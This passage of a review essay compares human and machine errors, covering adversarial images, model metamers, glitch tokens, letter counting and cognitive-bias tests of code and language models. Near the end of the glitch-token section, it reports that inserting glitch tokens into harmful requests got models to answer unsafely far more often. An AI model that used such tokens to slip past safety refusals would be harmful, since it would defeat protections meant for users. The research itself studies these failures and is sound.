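| Fooling image: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling image: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling image: guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling image: "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight images like television static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digit: guess the network's wrong answer from nine | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

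The two columns of results differ so much because of how Zhou and Firestone counted agreement. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses blindly will match the network once on average. They counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. A blind guesser has a 26% chance of two or more matches and a 37% chance of exactly one, so this rule would count about 45% of blind guessers as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half of the images.

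In those two experiments, thinking about the machine barely helped people match its labels. Participants who tried to guess the network's label matched it on 10.1% of images, and those who said what the picture looked like matched it on 10.0%.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using obvious features to rule out unsuitable answers. One fooling image contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". If the other options are random, "volcano" may be the only one that fits. So they showed 100 people ten of the images, each with four labels that fit its obvious features. For the orange curve, the options were volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, where chance was 25%, compared with 49.8% for another 100 people who chose from random labels. The network had assigned its labels more than 99% confidence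 with all 1,000 options available, including the ones that confused people.

The experimenters chose the competing labels by their own judgement, and agreement depends on how hard those labels are to rule out. The result also depended on the images. When the experimenters replaced them with others that a network had labelled the same way, agreement ranged from well above chance for the most recognisable set to below chance for the least recognisable. People did no better than chance overall on fooling images made by some methods. A few of the original images, such as one labelled "chainlink fence", look like the object. People can therefore anticipate some of a network's strange labels, mostly when the image has a visible feature that suggests the label and doesn't fit the alternatives.

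### Small changes and unlimited time

Fooling images are not photographs, and Elsayed's alterations were large. Veerabadran and colleagues tested in three experiments whether people respond to the small alterations that had first surprised researchers. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose which looked more like, for instance, a cat. The largest change to any pixel value was 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. The researchers used six networks to compute the alterations, and about 390 people took part in each experiment.

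The three experiments differed in what the two versions were:

- In the first, which had 389 participants, both came from a photograph of a cat. One alteration raised the networks' confidence in "cat" and the other lowered it.
- In the second, with 396 participants, the photograph showed something else. One version had an alteration towards "cat", and the other had the mirror image of that alteration.
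- In the third, with 389 participants, one version had an alteration towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one.

Each design addresses a weakness in the others. An alteration might make a cat look more cat-like simply by sharpening the picture, which could explain the first result but not the second. The second result could arise if people picked whichever picture looked more distorted. The third design uses the same two pictures with both questions, so anyone who always picked the sharper or the more distorted one would score exactly 50%.

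In all three experiments, people's choices were biased in the same direction as the networks'. They chose the predicted picture more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. The bias grew with the size of the alteration but was already measurable at 2/255, where people in the third experiment chose the predicted picture 52% of the time.

Such a small bias is detectable only because there were so many answers. Each person completed 96 real trials, or 24 for each size of alteration, so the 52% comes from roughly 9,300 answers. If everyone had guessed, the percentage would typically differ from 50% by about half a point, and the observed difference of two points is about four times that.

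Alterations computed on more than one design of network influenced people's answers. In another test, 396 people compared alterations computed on convolutional networks with alterations computed on vision transformers. They tended to find the transformers' alterations, which followed the edges of objects more closely, more convincing. Transformers are less like the visual cortex than convolutional networks are, so Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared bias to statistical patterns in photographs that both people and networks pick up. This evidence suggests that people respond at least slightly to the kind of faint pattern that Ilyas and his co-authors described.

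### The same direction with very different strength

The same alterations affect networks far more than people. At 2/255 in the third experiment, a network that was not used to make the alterations chose the predicted picture 85.3% of the time, while people chose it 52% of the time.

To compare these figures, suppose that an observer scores each of the two pictures for "cat" and picks the one with the higher score. If the difference between the scores is normally distributed across trials, with mean d and standard deviation σ, the observer makes the predicted choice with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The ratio d/σ is 0.05 for people (52%) and 1.05 for the network (85.3%), so by this measure the alteration affects the network about 20 times as strongly. Inattention explains little of the gap. Even if people guessed at random on a tenth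 of the trials, they would have made the predicted choice on only 52.2% of the rest.

An alteration can push a person and a network the same way and yet fool only the network. In an example with invented numbers, the visible content of a dog photograph adds −10 to an observer's score for "cat" over "dog", and the alteration adds +0.1 for a person and +15 for a network. The person's total is −9.9, so the person says "dog" without hesitation, while the network's total is +5, so it outputs "cat". In the paired task, both pictures have the same visible content, so the −10 cancels out and only the alterations can affect the choice. Even an effect of +0.1 will then show up over thousands of trials.

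These experiments are therefore evidence against the claim that networks respond to something people cannot perceive. They do not show that people share the failure, and in a separate check, people who classified single pictures made few errors even at 16/255. A network's response also only weakly predicts which pictures will sway people most. For individual pictures, the correlation between people's bias and that of a network not used in the attack was between 0.13 and 0.29.

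### What a fair comparison needs

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers read too much into strange machine errors because they neglect an old distinction from linguistics and psychology between what a system knows (competence) and what it does when tested (performance). Babies drop their toys as if they don't expect them to fall, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they know about falling but have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore look for a test that avoids this limitation before they conclude that the knowledge is missing.

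Distinguishing between lacking an ability and being unable to show it can also provide evidence of a real difference. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English words, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs but not the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language, not just the ability to speak.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or choosing different tasks that suit each. Elsayed and colleagues did the first by adding an artificial retina. Without one, a comparison may show only that screens and eyes lose fine detail. Some alterations are too small to change what an ordinary screen displays. Zhou and Firestone's experiments gave people a machine limitation by having them choose from fixed lists of labels. A network that must choose one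 of 1,000 labels cannot answer "coloured stripes", and a person with the same restriction might settle for "crossword puzzle".

Firestone describes research on small crops of photographs as an example of fitting the task to each observer. People recognise an object from a crop until it shrinks past a critical size, and then they suddenly fail. Networks had seemed to get worse gradually when tested on crops chosen to suit people, but a network failed just as suddenly when the crops were chosen to suit it. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, likewise warn that human bias can distort how researchers interpret such results. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the related mistake of judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

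For adversarial images, a fair test has at least three requirements.

**Equal viewing time**

The networks in these studies process a picture in a single pass from the first layer to the last. The brain's visual areas also send signals backwards, and people move their eyes to look again. Showing people a picture only briefly limits both the backward signals and the eye movements.

People and networks should choose from the same labels. The experimenter's choice of labels also matters, as the volcano example shows.

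gwern's objection rests on a requirement that is not among Firestone's three, which is that the attacker must have equal access to the network and the brain. No experiment can fully meet it. An attack on a network uses calculations of how a small change to each value in the image would affect the network's output, and nobody can calculate this for a brain. An attacker could try to estimate it by changing one value at a time and asking a person about the result. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Even if one answer per value were enough, an attack that needed new estimates at each of 200 steps would take about 30 million answers for a single picture.

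It is therefore unclear why people who have enough time aren't fooled. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that they may really be more robust, perhaps because of the brain's backward connections. Another possibility they raise is that people are just as vulnerable, but to alterations that nobody can find by attacking the kind of network used in the experiment.

Firestone's distinction bears mainly on the second premise of the argument against human comparison, that different errors imply a different mechanism. It is less useful for forecasting what a system will do. A car's camera system has no retina and chooses from its own list of labels. If those limitations cause its errors, the errors will occur on the road regardless of the system's competence. Firestone also describes a difference that persisted under fair conditions. Nine convolutional networks performed at or near chance at judging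 whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies Firestone's distinction to language models.

### Attacks computed on robust networks

An attacker without access to the brain can at best attack a network that resembles it more closely. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tried this with adversarially trained networks in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They compared four versions of one convolutional network: one with ordinary training and three trained on attacks of Euclidean length up to 1, 3 and 10, respectively.

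The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine kinds of animal. In the main comparisons, the alterations had a Euclidean length of up to 30. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random changes of length 30 do not stop people recognising the animal.

Alterations computed on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With alterations of length 30 computed on the network trained on attacks of length 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the attackers aimed for a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on length, had no such effect. The disruption changed little whether people saw the pictures for 100 milliseconds or as long as 800, so it does not depend on a very brief glimpse.

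Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second network of the same type, which had started from different random weights. The attackers had no access to this network's weights, which made the comparison with people more equal. People typically needed alterations about twice as large as this network did for the same amount of disruption, a far smaller gap than the one between people and ordinary networks.

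So the claim that attacks on more robust networks also change what people see is correct, with some qualifications. The alterations in this experiment were about five times as large as the usual ImageNet test allows. That test lets each value change by 4/255, which gives a length of at most 4/255 × √150,528 ≈ 6. Training on larger attacks did not always make the alterations more disruptive to people, since those from the network trained on attacks of length 10 disrupted people less than those from the network trained on length 3. The experiment also used only one design of network.

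Its results complicate the definition of an adversarial example. If nine in ten answers no longer name the animal in the original photograph, it is doubtful that the original label is still correct, and a network that changes its label has not made a non-human error. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, argues that this already happens within the usual limit of 8/255, so tests of robust accuracy count some reasonable answers as failures. His human evidence is slight. He showed a lecture audience two altered pictures with a short list of possible answers, and most people saw a road in what had been a picture of a house and a mountain in what had been a picture of the sea. Two hand-picked pictures cannot show how often this happens, and Dujmović and colleagues had already found how much a short list can affect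 people's answers.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated 19,943 images of digits on which networks were undecided or contradicted each other, and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. Many of the images divided people too, but one network trained only on correct labels predicted poorly where people would disagree. The correlation between its uncertainty about an image and the amount of disagreement among people was only 0.08. After further training on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74. Additional training on each participant's own answers improved the predictions for 241 of the 246 participants.

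### Images that are alike only to a machine

Researchers have also looked for pictures that look completely different to a person but that a network treats as the same, the opposite of an adversarial example. Psychologists call two physically different stimuli metamers if an observer cannot tell them apart, like two mixtures of light that look the same shade of yellow.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks, which are different images that produce nearly the same response in a network. They recorded the output of every unit at one stage of a network while it processed a photograph. Then they started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same outputs at that stage. Every later stage then also responds in nearly the same way, and the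 network gives the new image the photograph's label. If people disregard the same differences as the network, they should be able to recognise the object in the new image.

About 20 people in each experiment sorted the images into 16 categories. They did well with metamers from the early stages of a network, but their accuracy fell towards chance for the last stages, where many of the images looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard image networks in the first two experiments. Results were similar for networks that had learned without labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture. Two speech networks also produced late-stage metamers that sounded like noise.

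Gwern's objection about access has less force here, because the experimenters needed full access to the network to make the images but did not have to attack anyone's brain. They only tested whether people treat images as alike when the network does, and at the late stages people did not. However, the test does not show which differences networks detect and people disregard.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training on random changes of the same size did not make them easier to recognise. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how robust a network was and how recognisable its metamers were. A network can therefore become closer to people in its resistance to adversarial changes without becoming equally close in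 which differences between images it ignores.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, examined a simpler version of the same mismatch, using an attack that changes a picture by at least a set amount, rather than at most, while keeping the network's label correct. On CIFAR-10, after changes of Euclidean length 16, many of the pictures looked like coloured noise, but the network still labelled every picture correctly with almost complete confidence. Adversarial training did not make the attack less successful.

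To estimate how well people would do, Borji mainly used a second network of a different design. Its accuracy on the altered pictures fell to 48.5%. Random noise of the same magnitude reduced it to about 15%, so the attack leaves more of the object recognisable than noise does. The 48.5% reflects a difference between two networks and does not directly measure how well people would do. A pilot with five people also found a gap between people and the attacked network, but that is too few people to measure the gap's size.

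That difference fits another of Feather's results. The metamers that people failed to recognise were largely unrecognisable to other networks too, so much of what a network is insensitive to is specific to that network. If unrecognisable metamers prove that a network works by a different mechanism from people, they also prove that two networks trained on the same photographs work by different mechanisms from each other. Yet Borji's two networks labelled 93.5% and 90.2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, so they must have given the same, correct label to at least 83.7% of them. Using one of these networks to predict the other would have worked well on ordinary photographs and badly on the altered ones.

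## Glitch tokens and letter-counting mistakes

Attackers found the altered images and losing Go positions by searching for them, but language models also fail on text that anyone might type, such as a username or a question about the letters in "strawberry". Researchers understand these failures better than they understand adversarial images, because much of the trouble starts in one step, when software splits text into tokens.

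### Strings that models could not repeat

A language model stores each token's embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* describes how, in January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins were grouping tokens with similar embeddings in the language models GPT-2 and GPT-J, which share a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Most groups made sense, but a few odd strings kept appearing near the centres of unrelated groups. They included " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the opening space is part of the token), " TheNitromeFan" and "embedreportprint". Some were the usernames of people who posted in a Reddit forum for counting upwards, and others came from game logs or the code of online shops.

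When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions evaded such requests ("I can't hear you"), spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user. One string produced the answer "You are a banana." The researchers estimate that about 15% of this model's many thousands of answers contained " newcom", a piece of "newcomer" unrelated to any of the strings.

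A glitch token is a token that makes a model behave abnormally. Rumbelow and Watkins showed GPT-J three strings, each followed by a copy, and then a fourth string to copy. It copied only 17 of 85 glitch tokens, but all 100 English words and all 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits, so the failure can't be due to the strings looking strange. The model receives a nonsense string as several short tokens that appeared many times in its training data, but it receives " SolidGoldMagikarp" as one token.

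### How a vocabulary acquires untrained tokens

Engineers set the vocabulary before they train the model, usually with byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single characters as its tokens. It then finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a body of text and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, repeating this step until the vocabulary reaches the size the engineers want.

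Suppose the text just repeats an invented username, "zorp", six times and the word "zoo" three times. If two pairs are equally common, the procedure merges the one further left.

| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z + o | 9 | zo |
| 2 | zo + r | 6 | zor |
| 3 | zor + p | 6 | zorp |
| 4 | zo + o | 3 | zoo |

Now suppose the engineers train the model on different text, in which "zoo" and "zone" are common and "zorp" never occurs. This text gives the model many examples of the token "zoo" and some of "zo", which begins "zone", but none of "zorp" or "zor". The token "zor" was only a step in building "zorp", and it would go unused even if "zorp" were common, because the software always completes the merge. Byte-pair encoding keeps such intermediate tokens, so GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome" as well as " TheNitromeFan".

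Such a token can come from very little text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several tokens of the programming model StarCoder2 to single documents. One was a list of solutions to a Wordle game, which produced tokens for the names of Swiss German dialects.

If one of these tokens is absent from the training input, the slope of the loss with respect to its embedding is zero, so gradient descent leaves the embedding at its random starting values. Many engineers also use weight decay, which multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ is a small constant. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, weight decay alone shrinks an embedding to about 5% of its starting length in 100,000 steps.

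At the output, by contrast, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score at each position and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token comes next. For a token that never comes next, the slope is always positive, so training only lowers its score.

These two effects explain why GPT-J could copy nonsense but not " SolidGoldMagikarp". The embedding gave the rest of the model almost no information about which token it had received, and the model had learned never to produce that token. The two effects do not explain why the answer was "distribute" in one case and an insult in another.

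### Finding the tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo used these effects to find glitch tokens without first watching a model fail. If a model has separate embeddings for input and output, they measured the length of each input embedding, which is close to zero for untrained tokens under weight decay. Some models use the same embeddings for both. For these, they averaged the embeddings of tokens that they knew to be unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference vector u. They then calculated how far the direction of each embedding e is from that of u:

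1 − (e·u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖).

This is 0 when the two point in the same direction. Untrained tokens have values close to 0 because training has pushed all their scores down in the same way.

They checked the indicators on OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data. The indicators closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. They then gave the model prompts that should make it repeat a token, and counted the token as a failure if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. Of the 993 tokens with the most suspicious embeddings, 175 failed. Testing all 49,575 tokens turned up 191 failures, so testing only the most suspicious 2% had found 92% of them.

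In the models they examined, Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as severely under-trained. Comparing models with similar vocabularies supports their account of the cause. GPT-NeoX learned from the same text that its developers had used to build its vocabulary, and only 10 tokens failed. OLMo uses nearly the same vocabulary but learned from other text, and more than 170 failed. Similarly, " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, which has the same token but different training data.

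A forecaster with access to the weights can therefore list most of the inputs that will cause trouble before anyone types them. A forecaster without the weights can still get candidates from open models that share the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo did this and found that every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the candidates. However, a forecaster can't tell from such a list what the wrong answer will be.

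### Glitch tokens in current models

Glitch tokens still occur in recent models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and they tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models. The share of tokens that failed at least one of three tests ranged from 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% in the much older Mistral-7B.

The three tests come from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*. The model has to repeat the token, spell it out character by character, and say how many characters it has. Adding tests raises the total, as the results for Qwen3.8-27B show:

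| A token counts as a glitch if it fails | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 16,884 | 6.8% |
| Repetition or spelling | 23,706 | 9.5% |
| Repetition, spelling or length | 29,451 | 11.9% |

The extra tests explain only part of the gap, because repetition alone gives 6.8%, well above the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo usually found. Their method could not have produced 6.8%, since they tested only the most suspicious 2% of tokens and left out those that stand for an incomplete character. Their criterion was also stricter. A model that answers "physics" when asked to repeat the token "ysics" fails the exact match that Tang and colleagues require, but it may still give "ysics" a probability above 1%, in which case Land and Bartolo would not count the token.

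Rumbelow and Watkins had already separated these cases, classing 133 of their 374 problem tokens as truly weird and 241 as "merely confused". Many of the confused ones were pieces of familiar words. So the 11.86% does not mean that one token in eight makes Qwen produce insults or nonsense. Tang and colleagues also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning for the test, which may have raised the number of spelling and length errors.

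### What happens when the same text is cut differently

Software can usually divide a string into tokens in more than one way. Tang and colleagues used this to repair glitch tokens without changing the model. For each glitch token, they looked for sequences of normal tokens that spell the same string, tried up to eight promising ones on the model, and kept the best if it passed further checks. This repaired 87.5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B and 85.1% on average across the ten models.

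One example is the single token "fortawesome". A model given this token described a game about building forts. When a space split it into two ordinary tokens, "fort awesome", the model correctly described a library of icons. With the repair, the model also gave the relevant answer for the original string.

The model had therefore learned about the icon library but could not connect that knowledge to this one token. In the terms Firestone borrowed from linguistics, this is a failure of performance, not competence. Changing only how the text is split into tokens adjusts the input to the language model, just as a fair comparison of vision adjusts the input to the observer.

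The repair rate depends on the search. Undoing the last merge in Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens repaired about 42% of them, and splitting them into single characters repaired at most 51%. So the model handles some division of most glitch tokens well, but many other divisions fail. In more practical tasks with glitch tokens, such as answering questions about a name or copying it exactly, the repair raised the average accuracy of five models from 45.2% to 67.8%.

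Deleting the faulty tokens from the vocabulary is a poor alternative because it can make the model fail on other words. Qwen3.8-27B's tokenizer builds the token "Infrastructure" by first forming the glitch token "rastructure". When Tang and colleagues removed the merge that creates "rastructure", the tokenizer split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model began to fail on that word too.

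### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Cutting text into tokens also makes it hard for a model to count letters, even in common words. GPT-4's tokenizer divides "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026). The input doesn't show the model the letters, so to count the r's it needs to have learned that these tokens contain one, none and two, and then add them up. Capitals, spaces and punctuation change how the tokenizer divides the word, so the model has to learn the spelling many times over. The variants the paper lists involve 22 different tokens.

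They tested this explanation by training two models of about 800 million weights on the same data in the same order. In one model, they combined each token's embedding with information about its characters. This model counted a given letter in a word correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary model. For "strawberry", the ordinary model answered 2 and the modified one answered 3. Missing information about spelling is therefore one cause of the errors, but the modified model still got most words wrong, and neither model could spell a single word backwards.

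Datta, Marreddy and colleagues found a second cause in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026). They asked open models with 2 to 9 billion weights how often a letter occurs in a word, with correct answers spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3. The models did little better than guessing. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to read the count from a model's internal state. On words it had not seen, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time in most layers, including for words the model got wrong.

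Much of the information was therefore present in the model but did not reach the answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layers shifted probability away from the correct count and towards "1", which the model answered almost every time. Neither making the models about four times larger nor post-training helped. The classifier's success shows that "the model cannot see letters" is too simple an explanation. It does not prove that the model itself had counted the letters, because the classifier learned from a large set of labelled examples.

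### How recent models do

By November 2025, leading models answered the "strawberry" question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues could still get wrong answers from them by using misspelled or made-up words. In April 2026, the ChatGPT account on X announced that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry". A reporter then tried GPT-5.5, which found three in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry", which also has three (TechRadar, *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba*, 2026). This suggests that the model had learned the answer for "strawberry" rather than how to count letters.

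In May 2026 Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, counted two p's in "Google". The company replied that counting within words is a known challenge for language models, according to Financial Express' *Why Google’s AI cannot spell ‘Google’*.

In September a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen". It answered three, spelled the word out correctly, and kept answering three when the user objected. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) also reports that the voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question on to a stronger one, according to an OpenAI employee. The model had just spelled out all four e's, so a lack of spelling knowledge can't explain the mistake. It looks more like the failure that Datta and colleagues found, in which a model has the relevant information but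 does not use it.

People share these examples because they are embarrassing, so they don't show how often current models miscount. Results from Tang and colleagues give a rough idea of the rate for one 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B. Even without step-by-step reasoning, it gave the right number of characters for at least 88% of the tokens in its vocabulary, though that is a different task from counting one letter in a word made of several tokens.

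### The comparison with an unknown symbol

A person shown a letter from an unfamiliar alphabet can say that it is unfamiliar and copy it stroke by stroke. By that standard, a language model that answers "distribute" when asked to repeat a glitch token fails in a non-human way. But the person can see the parts of the symbol, while the model receives a single vocabulary entry whose embedding contains almost no information. The person has also seen unknown symbols before, whereas the model has had little or no training on how to respond to an untrained token.

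A closer parallel is a conversation in which a passing lorry drowns out a word. Most people would say they had not heard it, as GPT-3 did when it answered "I can't hear you". People sometimes guess the missing word, but they choose one that fits the sentence, whereas " newcom" fits none of the requests that produced it. This comparison makes some of the answers look ordinary, but others remain as strange as before.

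When counting letters, the model is more like a person who speaks English but has never learned to read. That person could count the r's in "strawberry" only by remembering what others had said about its spelling, and might well get it wrong. The comparison fails for "seventeen", because anyone who can count to four and has just recited the letters can count the e's.

A forecaster could have expected both kinds of failure from knowing how the software divides text, but not from knowing only how people read. Tokenization is therefore a useful warning sign of such failures.

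Glitch tokens can affect a model's safety as well as its reading and spelling. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests for each model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of these. When they split the same text into better tokens, the share fell to 6.1%. This result counts against the claim that such mistakes leave an assistant's human-like character intact, because a person who can't read one word of a harmful request does not usually become more willing to grant it.

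## Comparing the errors of people and language models

Someone who knew only how people read could not have predicted glitch tokens. But psychologists have documented many human mistakes, and researchers have used their findings to guess where language models will go wrong. Predictions based on human behaviour should work well here, because the models learned from text written by people who make these mistakes.

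### Tests built from human biases

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from what is rational. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) used four such biases to test two code-writing models, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen. For each bias, they altered programming problems in a way that should not change the right answer but might mislead a solver with that bias. They then checked whether accuracy fell and whether the wrong programs contained the flaw expected from that bias.

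Jones and Steinhardt's first test drew on the framing effect, in which describing the same options differently changes what people choose. With 600 lives at stake, people tend to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options are described as 400 certain deaths and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die, they tend to prefer the gamble. The researchers took the general point to be that irrelevant information can sway a decision, so they placed an unrelated function before each of 164 programming problems. The function's body was a single line, such as one that prints "Hello world!" or returns "False".

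Codex solved 32.9% of the original problems, but only 2.4% to 10.6% when the useless function came first, depending on which useless line it contained. On average, Codex repeated that line in 81% of its answers, compared with 4.5% without the function. CodeGen's accuracy fell from 25.6% to between 1.5% and 11.0%. The table shows how Codex did on the other three tests.

| Human bias | Change to the task | Result for Codex |
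|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: people's estimates stay too close to a number they have just seen | A similar but faulty program comes before the problem | 26% to 46% of answers contained a particular line from the faulty program |
| Availability: people think something is more common if examples come to mind easily | The task needs an unusual order of operations, such as squaring a sum instead of summing squares | Accuracy fell from 50% to 17%, and most of the new errors used the usual order |
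| Attribute substitution: people answer an easier question in place of a hard one | The program must have a name that describes a different calculation | Accuracy fell from 100% to under 5%, and 52% to 80% of programs did what the name described |

The availability result comes from only 12 combinations of operations, so 50% and 17% stand for six programs and two.

Jones and Steinhardt also used attribute substitution to find a dangerous error in Codex. They asked it for programs that delete the files that use every software package on a list. Codex was right 90% of the time when the list had one or two packages, but with three or more, at least 80% of its programs deleted files they should have kept, such as every file that used the first package.

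This is the clearest early success in predicting model errors from human psychology. For each of four human biases, Jones and Steinhardt named a specific flaw in advance and then found it. But they chose the biases themselves, so we cannot infer how often a bias picked at random from a psychology textbook would appear in a model.

### Whether copying is the human bias

Codex probably did not have the framing effect in the sense that people do. In the human experiment, people change their preference between two options, whereas Codex copied a line of text. Few programmers would end a function with "Hello world!" because the function above it did, though Jones and Steinhardt did not test any.

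The models' copying errors may have a simpler cause in their training. Their programming examples came from GitHub, where one unfinished function may often follow another. A model trained to predict the next token would then often be right to repeat the placeholder, even when the user wants a working program. The comparison with people helped to find the weakness, but someone who knew how the models learned would have had a better chance of predicting that the errors would be word-for-word copies.

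Anchoring allows a sharper test because in people it takes a particular form. They start from the number they have seen and adjust too little, so their answers tend to fall between that number and the estimate they would otherwise have given. Jones and Steinhardt put 14 questions from an old experiment to GPT-3, such as the length of the Mississippi, after telling it that the answer was above or below some figure. When that figure was 50% too high or too low, GPT-3's estimate moved towards it in 43% of cases, moved away from it in 11% and stayed the same in 14%. In the other 32%, the answer was gibberish. About two thirds of the changed estimates repeated the figure, which contradicted what GPT-3 had just been told. Many of the others fell between the figure and GPT-3's first estimate, as people's answers tend to.

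Some later tests share little more than a name with the human bias. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, used a benchmark that includes "compassion fade", which in people means feeling less moved to help as the number of people in need grows. Its test for this measures whether a model judging two answers changes its verdict when it sees the real names of the models that wrote them, so a high score would not support any forecast about compassion.

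If a model and a person have the same bias, we might expect the same remedies to work on both. Sumita and his co-authors tried two remedies that reduce bias in paid online labellers. Warning about the bias also reduced it in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other remedy, an instruction to answer as most people would, had little effect overall and made one bias much worse. When the prompt stated that most people preferred one of the answers, GPT-3.5 sided with the supposed majority, whichever answer that was, in 52% of pairs. With the instruction added, it did so in 96%. This is weak evidence of a difference from people, because a person who was told what most people preferred, and then asked to answer as most people would, might well have done the same.

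### Beliefs that interfere with logic

Copying is a less likely explanation for errors in judging whether an argument is valid. Consider the argument that all students read, some readers write essays, and therefore some students write essays. It is invalid because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. People often accept it because they believe the conclusion. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors.

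For *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new problems of this kind, so that the models could not have memorised the answers, and gave them to people and to five language models. Believable conclusions misled both the people and the models. Even among problems of the same type, those that people got wrong more often were also harder for the models, and the models were less confident about problems that took people longer.

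The similarity was weaker in a card puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you must turn over D and 7, because only a card with a D and no 3 would break it. Most people choose D and 3, the symbols the rule mentions. They do better when the rule is familiar, for example that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

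The models also did better with realistic rules, though for two of the five the advantage was only marginally significant. But when they were wrong, they tended to choose different cards than people did. They chose the two cards named in the rule less often, and an irrelevant card such as F more often. A forecaster who relied on human results would have correctly predicted which version of the puzzle is harder, but would often have been wrong about which cards the models chose. The finding about card choices is less secure than the one about realistic rules, because scoring the models' answers differently brought some of their errors closer to people's.

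Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the shared effect of belief. The models may have learned faulty inferences from human text, or people and models may have developed the same habit separately, because most of what both encounter is believable and expecting believable conclusions usually works. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Sentences that mislead readers

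"While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is a garden-path sentence. Readers first think the man hunted the deer, and have to revise this when they reach "ran". *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on four kinds of garden-path sentence and three other difficult structures. The people and models then answered a question about each sentence, such as whether the man hunted the deer. The intended answer is no, because the sentence does not state what he hunted.

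People answered 28.3% of these questions correctly. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to low, got 46.8% right on garden-path sentences and 93.7% on the other structures. With more reasoning, its overall accuracy rose from 66% to about 89%.

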